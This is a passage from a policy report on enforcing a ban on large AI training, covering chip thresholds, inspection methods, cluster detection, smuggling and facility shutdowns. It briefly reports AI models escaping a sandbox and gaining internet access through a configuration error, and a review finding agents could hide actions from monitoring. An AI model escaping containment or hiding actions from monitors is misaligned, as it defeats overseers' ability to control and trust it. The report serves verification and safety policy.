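| Lower limit for one chip | 1,600 | 0.1 | Whether a dense chip is in the strictest export category |
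| Main limit for one chip | 4,800 | 0.3 | Whether any chip is in that category |
| Limit for case-by-case review | 21,000 | 1.3 | How BIS judges an application to export to China |
| MIRI draft | 253,184 | 16 | Whether a set of chips must be in a declared facility |
| Data-center rule | 12,000,000 | 758 | Whether a data center's foreign customers trigger a license |

The American data-center rule still depends on the definition of a single chip. It restricts shipments only of chips that BIS already controls, so a data center using only weaker, uncontrolled chips could be any size. The MIRI draft doesn't have this problem. Even with a TPP of 4,799 each, just below the main export limit, 53 chips in one building would exceed the draft's limit. Making weaker chips wouldn't get around it, because a buyer would need proportionally more of them.

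Adding up capacity this way also subjects some ordinary equipment to the rules. The MIRI draft explicitly counts GPUs, which include gaming cards, as AI chips. Suppose a top gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory and a TPP of 6,700. Thirty-eight such cards would exceed the draft's limit on computing capacity, and 41 would exceed its separate limit of 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Few people own that many, but a large gaming café might. Because chips in the same place count as a cluster, the café would have to register as a declared facility even if its customers only played games.

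Far fewer machines could reach the threshold if they are desktop computers with a lot of memory. In some of these, the CPU and the graphics processor share a single pool of memory. If all of it counts as "accelerator memory", which the draft doesn't settle, 11 desktops with 128 gigabytes each would form a covered cluster. So would three with 512 gigabytes each, even though they have far less computing capacity than 16 H100s.

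The draft could spare the desktops and still hinder illegal training across many small sites if it applied the memory limit only to sets of chips that also have a minimum computing capacity, such as four H100-equivalents. The gaming café is a harder case because its cards could train a model overnight. The café would need either an exemption or occasional inspections.

### Training or inference?

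Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out whether the chips are serving customers or carrying out a prohibited training run.

The least intrusive method is to measure electricity use. A large training run tends to keep thousands of chips busy in step for weeks, while inference for the public rises and falls with demand. A program could learn to recognize these patterns from examples of known jobs. However, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think classifying work by power use is likely to be difficult if a government is trying to deceive the inspectors. An operator could change the pattern on purpose, and a program trained on honest users' jobs would have no examples of such changes. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful if inspectors can see the site's code for a while, because the inspectors could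 then record how each of the site's real jobs looks from outside.

Even a good classifier would create work for inspectors. If it labeled 99% of jobs correctly and a site ran 10,000 jobs a month, it would mislabel about 100 of them. Inspectors would need the right to examine those jobs more closely, and a violator would try to make its training look like the jobs that usually cause false alarms.

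Scher and Thiergart consider it more promising to restrict the network. When many chips train one model together, they repeatedly exchange gradients, the numbers that indicate how to adjust each parameter. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one full set of gradients takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits each, while a customer's question and the answer take up only a few kilobytes. Inspectors could therefore divide a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Each group could still answer questions, but the groups couldn't efficiently train a large model together.

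This approach doesn't require inspectors to see any code, and Scher and Thiergart think it needs only minor changes to existing technology. But it would not be enough to enforce the MIRI limits, because a group of 128 H100s could complete a prohibited run of 10^24 operations by itself in about three months. Inspectors would have to require much smaller groups, which might be too small to run the largest models, or combine the slow network with other checks.

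One such check is to account for all of a site's computing time. The operator declares what every chip did, and inspectors verify a sample of the declarations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two sets of devices that could help. Network taps would copy the data that passes between chips, so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work. Power meters and similar sensors would show the total amount of computing, while a separate computer that both sides trust would repeat parts of the declared work to see whether the results matched. This is easier than classification because inspectors only have to test a specific claim.

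The larger the site, the smaller the share of chip time that inspectors can leave unexplained. If they can account for 95% of the chip-hours each month, the missing 5% at a site with 1,000 H100s would be enough for a training run of about 1.3×10^23 operations, which the draft permits with approval. At a site with 10,000, it would be enough for 1.3×10^24, which is illegal. The largest sites have hundreds of thousands of chips, so inspectors there could accept only a small fraction of 1%.

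None of this is ready to use at scale. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, expect operators to be able to get around the devices until researchers solve a long list of technical problems. They also limit their proposal to activities that use thousands of chips for several months, far above the MIRI line. They consider staff interviews and whistleblower protections much closer to ready, though how well these work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

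### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

These methods work best if training and inference look different, but reinforcement learning makes them look more alike. The model attempts many problems, a program scores its answers, and the computer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. A model that reasons at length may write thousands of words for each attempt, so the chips can spend most of a training run generating text, as they do when serving customers.

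An inspector who watched only the power meters might see long periods of inference and short bursts of training. Slow network connections also become less effective at preventing training, because the chips that write attempts at solving problems don't have to exchange gradients constantly. They need only to receive problems, send out text, and collect an updated copy of the model from time to time. Inspectors could respond by recording every new version of a model that enters a group of chips, since an operator that only serves customers has little reason to replace its model every few hours.

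The MIRI draft counts reinforcement learning as training, but it doesn't specify whether the operations a model uses to generate its attempts at a task count toward the limit. If they don't, much of the computation that improves the model would be exempt from the limit. Counting them would give the operator an incentive to claim that the generated text was for customers, and inspectors would need to see the text or who received it to disprove this.

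A ban that also restricted dangerous uses of finished models would require even closer inspection. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that an existing one isn't being used for research toward superintelligence. Using a model to help design a better training method and using one to help a student with homework are both inference, and they differ only in content.

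### AI or scientific computing?

The number of bits used for each number offers a way to separate neural networks from traditional scientific computing. Simulations of weather or physics often use 64-bit numbers, because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. Neural networks tolerate such errors well, so developers train them with 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers to save time. The MIRI draft would let inspectors restrict the number formats that a site's chips can use. A supercomputer without fast 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic could still run most of its simulations but would train neural networks slowly.

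The method has two weaknesses. An operator can still train a network with longer numbers if it accepts the slower speed, so a very large machine would remain a concern. Banning short numbers would also hurt scientists, who increasingly use neural networks in projects that mostly have nothing to do with superintelligence. Some weather services now produce forecasts with them as well as with equations, and biologists use them to predict the shapes of proteins.

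### Exempting hospitals, universities and weather services

Any broad hardware rule will cover institutions that most people would want to keep running. The MIRI draft, for example, requires owners to power off AI hardware whenever inspectors can't verify its use, and a weather service that was offline for a week might miss a hurricane. Lawmakers can protect these institutions in several ways.

Officials could exempt small users. The MIRI draft does this with its 16-chip limit, which would exempt a hospital that reads X-rays on a single server. The abandoned American rule of January 2025 similarly exempted low-volume chip orders from licensing, including orders from universities and research organizations, as Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported. Size-based exemptions are easy to apply, but officials have to add up each buyer's orders so that a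 large project can't qualify by buying its chips in small batches. These exemptions also don't help a national weather service or a university with a supercomputer.

Exempting whole institutions, as New York does for public research, would solve that problem but leave some very capable machines uninspected. A university supercomputer typically serves hundreds of research groups, and its managers don't know in detail what each group is running. One group could train a prohibited model there without the university knowing.

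Exemptions for particular uses are more precise. The American data-center rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as software that suggests products to shoppers. Holland & Knight say that the chips must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for this purpose, and that the exemption requires an online report. If a foreign data center later switches to a restricted use, it needs new permission even for chips it has already installed, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

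The word "exclusively" makes violations easier to prove, since running any other job on the machine is a violation. It suits a company that runs one product all day. But a hospital that analyzes scans in the daytime and lets its researchers use the same chips at night would lose the exemption or have to buy separate hardware for each purpose. Without inspections, the government can rely only on the operator's report.

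The MIRI draft keeps large institutions under inspection but lets the inspections vary by site. Sites unlikely to be used for AI could receive lighter checks. Military and intelligence sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other countries may see this as unfair. It would also weaken inspection at the sites where a government could most easily hide a project.

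Under the draft, an exemption can also cover a single training run rather than the whole building. The draft's technical body could allow a medical project to exceed the limit of 10^24 operations under supervision, or approve smaller projects of the same type almost automatically, unless the United States or China objected. Exempting a hospital's cancer model would leave the hospital's other work subject to the ordinary rules.

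This precision requires inspections that reduce privacy. Before any run above 10^22 operations, the technical body's staff may examine all the training data, which for a hospital could include patient records. The draft requires supervised access, logs and protection against copying, and inspectors may not take data away. Many hospitals would still need new legal authority, or their patients' consent, before letting foreign officials see the files. A weather service, whose data are mostly temperatures and wind speeds, could accept the same terms much more easily.

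## Can existing facilities be found?

Inspectors can examine only the chips they know about, so enforcing a ban on existing facilities starts with finding them. Each government has to find the clusters on its own territory, including those whose owners don't report them. It must also persuade other governments that it has found them all and hidden none. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign-policy institute in Washington, reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. American officials would therefore do most of the searching, and foreign inspectors would want to check their work.

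A government can order its own citizens to report their chips, and it can demand sales records and send police into buildings. Foreign inspectors rely on what the host country lets them see and what their own governments learn from satellites, informants and spies.

### MIRI's estimates by cluster size

In an appendix to their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues rate how useful eleven tools would be for finding clusters of six sizes. The table below lists the tools they consider very useful at each size and the date by which they think officials could have registered every cluster of that size. The ratings and dates are their judgments, since no government has tried such a search.

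| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 operations | All registered by | Very useful to a country's own officials | Very useful to foreign inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Reporting duty, sales records, inspections, satellites and aircraft, interviews | Reporting duty, sales records, inspections, satellites and aircraft, power data, whistleblowers |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Same as for 100,000 | Same as for 100,000, plus black-market monitoring |
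| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Reporting duty, sales records, inspections, interviews | Reporting duty, sales records, inspections, whistleblowers, black-market monitoring |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | Reporting duty, inspections, interviews, buyouts, stings, black-market monitoring | Same as for 1,000 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Reporting duty, buyouts, stings, black-market monitoring | Reporting duty, sales records, whistleblowers, black-market monitoring |
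| 1 | 32 years | Never | None | None |

For clusters of 10,000 chips or fewer, the registration dates nearly match the time a cluster would need to complete a prohibited run of 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues probably chose the dates partly for that reason. If so, the dates are goals as much as forecasts. The dates don't match at 100,000 chips, because a cluster that size could finish several prohibited runs on the first day unless inspectors were already there.

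The dates also depend on a lot of preparation. Before the treaty took effect, governments would already be monitoring clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents. On day one, officials would go to the major data centers to stop anyone from removing chips, while aircraft watched for suspicious activity. A government that began looking only after signing would take longer.

Most of the chips would come under monitoring early, because a few large clusters hold most of them. Scher and colleagues estimate how quickly this would happen by fitting a curve to data on known AI supercomputers. If hidden clusters differ in size from the known ones, the curve will not fit them.

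The treaty would give owners 120 days to move their chips into declared facilities, but Scher and colleagues expect officials to need two years to find the smallest covered clusters. For about 20 months after the deadline, the authorities would depend on the honesty of many small owners.

### Above 10,000 chips

Sites this large are hard to build unnoticed, and companies usually publicize them. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, announced Meta's Hyperion data center in July 2025, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recounts. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, maps large American sites without special access. It combines satellite images with building permits and other local legal documents, then publishes each site's owner, cost and power, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

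An analyst usually starts with a permit or a company statement that points to a location. Satellite images then show whether anyone has built there. The cooling equipment is the best clue to what is inside.

In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory calculate that 10,000 H100-equivalents give off about 10 megawatts of heat but fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-meter building looks unusual.

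Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a test by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognize data centers. It found every site in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to establish where detection fails, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip limit is based on this analysis alone. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

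Investigators can also look for a site's electricity supply. A site with 100,000 H100s needs about 120 megawatts, and Scher and colleagues point out that the power lines and substations for such a load are visible even in public satellite images. Burying the lines would take a long time, and the digging would be visible by satellite. National electricity statistics are much less helpful. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* projects that American AI data centers will use 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, and 120 megawatts is only about half of 1% of that. So officials would have to look at individual grid connections.

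A search for large electricity users would also turn up aluminum smelters, desalination plants and cryptocurrency mines, which draw similar amounts of power to deep-learning facilities. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every smelter to check that nobody has converted it into a data center. This is feasible because a country has few smelters.

These methods become less reliable if a government hides a site. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to conceal 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a 100,000-chip underwater site is technically possible but would be a much harder way to evade a treaty than the alternatives, partly because other countries could detect it during construction. An underwater site is much harder to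 find once it is finished. Underground sites are easier to maintain than underwater ones and easier to hide during construction, but they may be easier to detect afterward.

### Why searching for buildings fails at 5,000 chips

Below 10 megawatts, facilities lose their distinctive features as they get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten say that a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents typically uses air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container, and its cooling units resemble ordinary air conditioners. Drones can take sharper pictures than satellites, but only of the outside, and the host country can refuse to let them fly.

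Scher and Thiergart conclude that enforcers should track chips rather than rely on finding buildings. A site with 5,000 H100s, their example, draws about 6 megawatts, about as much as 5,500 American homes. They think a national government could probably hide such a site if it already had the chips. The government wouldn't need a new building, since about 500 existing data centers worldwide can supply more than 10 megawatts each. Sites of this size matter because developers may be able to train one model across several of them.

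The estimate of 500 is rough. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a range of 335 to 1,325 from the same 2023 industry survey by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who thought they had probably missed some company-owned and Chinese sites. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centers could supply at least 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. Millions of ordinary commercial customers also use roughly that much electricity.

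Most data centers in such a search would be irrelevant. Scher and Thiergart report that more than 80% of data center electricity in 2024 was used for work other than AI. Some sites run classified government networks, and their owners would strongly resist foreign inspectors. Inspectors who got in would look for AI chips anyway, so Scher and Thiergart would rather start with the chips.

Facilities become harder to find by their power use as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips perform about 1.6 times as many operations per watt each year. At that rate, computing capacity that needed 6 megawatts in one year would need about 1.5 megawatts three years later, and a power search that could barely detect the older site would miss the newer one. The factories able to make advanced AI chips are much easier to keep track of, since Scher and Thiergart count fewer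 than 20.

They still want governments to look for buildings. For domestic regulation, where most companies obey the law and employees can report those that don't, they think focusing on data centers may be enough. Tracking chips from the factory is also much more useful for future chips than for the millions already sold, whose history investigators have to reconstruct from records.

### Following the sales records

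Scher and colleagues describe a search that starts with the companies that sold the hardware. Officials collect several years of sales records from chip makers such as NVIDIA, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. They add up what each customer bought, subtract the chips that the customer has declared, and ask where the rest went. If the customer resold them, the officials question the next buyer. An inspector then visits the final address and counts the chips there.

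Tracing chip sales works well for the largest buyers, who order directly from manufacturers and keep accounts. Even secret government projects probably bought their chips through a traceable company at some stage. Foreign inspectors would only need to check a random sample of invoices against the totals the host country reported.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI's public research has already used these records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78%) to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

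Epoch knows far less about where the chips are than about who owns them. Its catalog of large data centers accounts for only 15% of the total, or about 3 million chips. Epoch can name the owner of more than 12 million others, but the buildings that house them aren't in the catalog. The 15% is a poor guide to what a government could find, because Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources. A government could order Microsoft or Google to list its addresses.

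The chips without a known owner are a more serious problem. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A real cluster would almost certainly be much smaller, since the missing chips probably belong to many owners in many countries. But even 1% of the missing chips, about 10,000, could complete a run of 10^24 operations in little more than a day.

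Sales records have other weaknesses. Small buyers often go through several resellers, and bankrupt companies may sell their servers without keeping good accounts. For this reason, Scher and colleagues rate the records as very useful to domestic officials only down to 1,000 H100-equivalents. They rate the records as very useful to foreign inspectors even at 16, which seems optimistic because an inspector who checks a sample of invoices is unlikely to notice two missing servers.

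### How many chips have already left the record?

For several years, American export controls have given smugglers a reason to hide chips from sellers and the U.S. government. The scale of this smuggling shows how many chips can disappear from sales records even when a government is trying to track them.

In the newest estimate, Epoch AI calculates with 90% confidence that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through the end of 2025. The median of 660,000 is about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity and roughly what Elon Musk's xAI had at the time. Indictments and investigative reporting provide evidence of nearly 300,000. The rest of the median is an inference about undetected smuggling, so it depends on how often investigators and journalists discover a shipment.

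Earlier estimates were less precise but consistent with this. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024 alone, with a median of about 140,000. Scher and colleagues put the total at 100,000 to 1 million H100s.

Some reported diversions are large. CNAS (2025) describes a smuggler who reportedly handled a $120 million order of servers containing 2,400 H100s for a Chinese customer. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, those chips could perform 10^24 operations in about five days. Authorities in Singapore arrested three people suspected of diverting AI servers worth $390 million. At the same price per chip, that would be about 7,800 H100s, although the servers may have contained other chips. Most of the Chinese sellers in the reports CNAS reviewed said they worked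 with several distributors and used foreign shell companies.

Many smuggled chips probably sit in ordinary Chinese data centers, where the local authorities could find them if they wanted to. If China joined a treaty sincerely, its own reporting rules would bring most of them back into the record. American inspectors who doubted its sincerity would have a harder job, because they couldn't compare China's declarations with a complete list of the chips it had received. They could watch the black market for signs that a state project was buying there. Scher and colleagues rate this as very useful for clusters of 10,000 chips or fewer.

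Chip smugglers' customers now mostly want to run commercial AI services, and can do so openly once the chips arrive. Under a worldwide ban, buyers would have to keep the machines secret for as long as they ran. That would reduce demand, but could also raise the price a determined buyer would pay.

### From 100 chips down to one

A cluster of 100 H100s can belong to a university department or a small start-up. Satellites and power meters can't detect clusters this small, so officials depend on people to disclose them. Scher and colleagues emphasize reporting requirements and financial incentives most. A government could buy the chips outright, or the owner could keep them in a monitored facility in return for cheaper electricity. The government would also buy broken chips, at a lower price, so that nobody repaired them in secret.

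An honest owner of a 16-chip cluster has little reason to refuse a buyout at a fair price. Anyone who refuses would have to hide expensive equipment that ages quickly and can't be sold legally. But a fair market price won't persuade someone who wants the cluster for a prohibited project. Buyouts therefore leave the police with fewer owners to investigate, but they don't catch the most dangerous ones.

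The police can find some of the other facilities through sting operations, in which officers pose as buyers or sellers of unregistered chips. Stings work best against newcomers who still need hardware or want to get rid of it. They don't reveal a group that bought its chips before the ban and stays out of the market. Governments also can't easily run stings abroad, because undercover police work in another country violates its sovereignty.

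Scher and colleagues don't expect anyone ever to register single chips. One H100 would take 32 years to complete a run of 10^24 operations, so an isolated chip hardly matters. But officials who can't see single chips also can't see someone collecting them. A buyer could assemble a covered cluster by buying seventeen chips one at a time, and no seller would have had reason to report a sale.

### Location checks built into chips

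Engineers could make chips harder to collect by designing them to report their location. Scher and Thiergart describe a method based on response times. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip answers with a digital signature that only its secret key can produce. The server measures how long the answer takes.

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server sends a message to a chip and the answer arrives 10 milliseconds later, the signal has traveled at most 2,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. Measurements from servers in several cities can narrow down the area. The chip's owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away than it is, but can't make the signal travel faster.

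The secret key is the weak point, because anyone who extracts it from the chip can produce valid answers from a machine elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart therefore think the method probably requires chips with better protection against tampering. Even when the method works, it may show only which country or region a chip is in. That is enough to reveal an illegal export, but not to find a hidden room in the country where the chip is supposed to be.

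Most chips already in use would need a software update before they could report their location. According to Scher and colleagues, modern chips have the necessary security features, but the tracking software doesn't exist. Their plan would require location tracking in every update that improves a chip's performance or security, though an owner who wanted to stay hidden could keep using the old software. Scher and colleagues expect the method to help somewhat against individuals and small groups with up to about 100 chips, but not against a national government, which could probably defeat the protections on current hardware.

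Scher and Thiergart also mention adding a separate reporting device next to an existing chip. This could stop a registered chip from disappearing, but someone would have to find the chip first. A law requiring location checks in all new chips would not cover the roughly 20 million older ones, though it would become more useful as those wore out. If every working chip eventually had to report each day, inspectors would have a reason to visit when one stopped reporting.

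### Inspections on suspicion

All these methods produce suspicions, and officials usually have to enter a building to confirm them. A country's own police may need only a search warrant. For inspections across borders, a treaty needs to give each member the right to request a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a place that the host country hasn't declared.

The requesting government would present its evidence, such as an unexplained power line or a witness statement. Inspectors would then guard the site's exits and walk through the building looking for racks, cooling pipes and network cables. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would recognize a large data center immediately from inside. They rate inspections as very useful for finding facilities as small as 100 H100-equivalents, but less useful for finding 16, which could fit in a single cabinet.

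Any warning gives the host a chance to move small equipment. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) says that a state could also hide extra chips inside a declared data center, either in rooms that supposedly hold none or among the declared machines. Inspectors would therefore need access to the whole building and a way to identify each chip. The paper also suggests monitoring purchases of data center equipment. Those purchases could lead inspectors to a site even if the chips had left no record.

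Random visits can't replace good evidence. If 100 teams each inspected one site every working day, they would need between 100 and 300 working days to visit every data center that could supply 0.1 megawatts, and that doesn't include warehouses or offices. Military bases are also harder to inspect because the host has legitimate secrets there. Scher and Thiergart recommend that governments keep AI data centers out of sensitive military facilities to avoid this conflict.

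A country's refusal to admit inspectors would be some evidence that it was hiding a violation. Baker and colleagues draw a comparison with nuclear non-proliferation, where other countries may presume this when inspectors are blocked. However, a country might also refuse because it expects false accusations or spying, so the other members would need to decide in advance how much weight to give a refusal.

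### How long could a state keep a project secret?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, describes in its Plan A a future in which the United States and China agree to put their chips under joint inspection. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by one of the plan's contributors, says the group expects the two countries to locate 98.5% of existing chips. The group calculates that if China hid the remaining 1.5% of its own chips and used them to develop military AI, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

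The 98.5% figure looks demanding given the smuggling estimates. Epoch AI says that nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents equal about a quarter of the computing capacity China acquired legally or made itself. This implies that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from those sources at the end of 2025. Adding Epoch's median estimate for smuggling, which is higher than 300,000, brings the total to nearly 1.9 million, and 1.5% of that is about 28,000. Inspectors who found every legal chip and 95% of the smuggled ones would still miss 33,000. The legal share may grow before any treaty begins, which would make the target easier to reach.

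The estimate of more than a decade depends on how much computation a decisive AI system would need. At the speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, 28,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in about 10 hours. In seven months, they could match the largest training runs of 2025, which used about 5×10^26 operations. The AI Futures Project must therefore expect either that a decisive system would need far more computation than those runs or that a secret team would progress slowly.

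Better algorithms could shorten the wait considerably. If the secret team kept up the threefold annual improvement that Scher and colleagues cite for the whole industry, it could do 243 times as much with the same chips after five years. If isolation slowed the improvement to 1.5 times a year, it could do only about eight times as much. But chips wear out, and without a supply of new ones the project could lose much of its capacity before the decade ended.

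The project would need more than a decade, and whether it stayed secret that long would depend mainly on the people involved. Scher and colleagues point out that even a carefully divided state project employs many researchers, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might talk. Suppose 500 people know enough to expose a project, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. The project then has a 61% chance of staying secret for the first year and less than a 1% chance of staying secret for ten. If each person's chance is 1 in 10,000, the project has a 61% chance of staying secret for all ten years.

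Nobody knows which of these rates is closer to the truth. Scher and colleagues think whistleblowers would probably come forward. They argue that governments would sign such a treaty only if fear of AI were widespread, and that some people inside a secret project would share that fear. But the project's managers would try to recruit people who didn't share it, and informants would need a safe way to reach foreign inspectors and a country willing to take them in.

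## What does it take to shut down a working facility?

Once officials find a facility, they have to decide what closing it means. An order can require the operator to stop training, switch off the power, seal the building, remove the chips or destroy them. It can also let the site keep running under supervision. The table below gives rough estimates for a site with tens of thousands of AI chips and a cooperative owner.

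| Measure | Time to carry out | Time to reverse | How an outsider could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop training only | Minutes to hours | Minutes to hours | Inspectors inside, or checks of what the chips computed |
| Cut the power | Hours | Hours to days | Power meters and heat images |
| Seal the site | Days | Days | Seals, cameras and repeat visits |
| Remove the chips | Weeks to months | Weeks to months, if the owner gets them back | Counts by serial number before and after the move |
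| Destroy the chips | Weeks to months | Months if factories still sell chips, perhaps a decade if they don't | Inspectors who watch the destruction |
| Convert to supervised use | Days to post inspectors, months to install equipment | Hours, once the owner expels the inspectors | Permanent inspectors, cameras and meters |

Cutting the power is easy to see from outside, because a site that draws no electricity gives off no heat. But large data centers have batteries and diesel generators, so disconnecting the power line doesn't immediately stop the machines. Inspectors would have to disable the generators too. Seals show the next inspector that someone has gone in, but they don't keep a determined owner out.

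The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules for closing a chemical weapons factory before it is demolished. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty, lists the steps in *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*. The owner disconnects the production equipment, blocks the pipes with plates, and cuts the road and rail links that heavy transport would need. Workers may make safety repairs but may not replace any process equipment. The equivalent in a data center would be locking the circuit breakers, removing the fast cables between servers, and stopping hardware deliveries.

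Under the convention, if a government temporarily converts a weapons factory into a plant for destroying weapons, restarting production there must take at least as long as it would at a closed factory. Lawmakers could similarly judge a data center by how long it would need to resume training.

### OpenAI's two pauses

Stopping training is the fastest measure, and OpenAI did it twice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused its frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. OpenAI says it suspended for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release, and held back its largest planned run until August 28.

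In September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It also paused internal use of its frontier models. Training resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

A large training run is easy to interrupt because the software regularly saves a copy of the model's parameters in case the hardware fails. The company loses at most the work since the last copy and can resume from there later. A government order could therefore stop a run within a day if the company obeyed.

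OpenAI's pauses were voluntary, and outsiders had to take its word for most of what happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the restart on October 23, more than three weeks after it happened. Satellite images would probably not have revealed either the pause or the restart, since a company that serves the public has plenty of other work for its chips.

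METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, examined some of OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026. They found several weaknesses, including one that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The review covered security and didn't test whether training had stopped, but its findings give inspectors a reason not to rely only on a company's own logs.

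### Closing a mixed-use data center

Taking the chips out of a large site is much slower, especially when ordinary computing shares the building. Suppose a data center draws 100 megawatts. Its 50,000 H100s use 60 megawatts, at 1.2 kilowatts each, and the rest goes to ordinary servers that run websites, payrolls and hospital records. The government wants to destroy the AI chips and leave everything else working.

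The operator should stop all training before the inventory starts. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, these chips could perform 10^25 operations in about 56 hours, so a site that kept training through a week-long inventory could complete three runs of that size.

Inspectors then record each chip's type, serial number and location, and how it connects to the others. The MIRI draft requires the same details in its register of covered clusters. At eight chips per server, there are 6,250 servers to check. If a team needs five minutes per server, ten teams would finish in 52 working hours. They would also need to search the storerooms for spare chips and compare the serial numbers with sales records.

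Finding out who depends on the machines may take longer. A shop's website could run on an ordinary server but send each customer's question to a language model in the next hall, so switching off that hall would break the site. Large online services often keep copies of their systems in several cities and can redirect users within minutes, but a small firm with all its machines in the facility needs notice and help with the move. Customers who need AI chips would have to find them at another permitted site, and there may not be enough chips available if many sites close in the same month.

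If the government instead supervised the chips on site, the ordinary servers might be moved out. In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues ask governments to avoid keeping AI chips beside unrelated computers because mixed sites are harder to verify, but they acknowledge that separating the two could be more trouble than inspecting them together.

Customers also need time to save their data. Copying 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) would take 46 days over one connection of 100 gigabits a second, or less than five days over ten. The operator could also send hard drives by truck, but inspectors couldn't easily tell what was on them, because companies normally encrypt their customers' files.

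The operator then has to reduce the electrical load gradually. Electricity supply on a grid must match demand at every moment, and if 60 megawatts of demand disappeared at once, power stations would briefly produce too much. The operator and the grid company could agree to switch off 5 megawatts every ten minutes, which would take two hours. The cooling and fire protection would stay on. Most large grids could cope with losing one such site, but a national closure would be much harder. Epoch AI projects 20 gigawatts or more for American AI data centers in late 2027, which is over 300 times what this site's AI chips draw, so officials would have to spread the shutdowns over days or weeks.

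Once the servers are off, the main risk is theft. If 1% of the chips were stolen on the way to the shredder, those 500 H100s could complete a prohibited run of 10^24 operations in about 23 days. The MIRI draft lets inspectors watch each transfer, and its technical body can demand a record of everyone who has held the chips. In an emergency, such as a fire, the owner could move the chips first and report it afterward. The chemical weapons rules are stricter. According to the OPCW, a government must prevent stored weapons from leaving the storage site, except for destruction. That rule would suit chips awaiting destruction, which have no legitimate reason to go anywhere else.

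Under the MIRI draft, nobody may destroy AI chips without oversight, or salvage or resell their parts without permission. Even broken chips count as working until the technical body certifies their destruction. Similarly, in the chemical weapons records, OPCW (2018) left a former factory at Falluja in Iraq out of its count because inspectors had verified its destruction but the organization had not yet certified it.

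Scher and colleagues leave the method of destruction to a later annex. Crushing a chip is much simpler than dismantling a factory full of toxic material. If inspectors checked one chip's serial number and watched a machine crush it every ten seconds, they would get through 50,000 chips in about 17 eight-hour days. The waste would still need proper disposal.

An emptied AI hall still has a grid connection and cooling, so an owner who obtained new chips could restart it without a year or two of construction. Some local rules already require owners to clear out disused sites. Columbia Law School's *Decommissioning Data Centers* describes an ordinance in Susquehanna County, Pennsylvania, that gives owners twelve months after the end of a data center's useful life to remove the cables, electrical components and other equipment. The paper also suggests that governments could use the grid connections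 of abandoned sites for renewable energy. Under a ban, this would also make it harder to convert the building back.

### Trained models survive the closure

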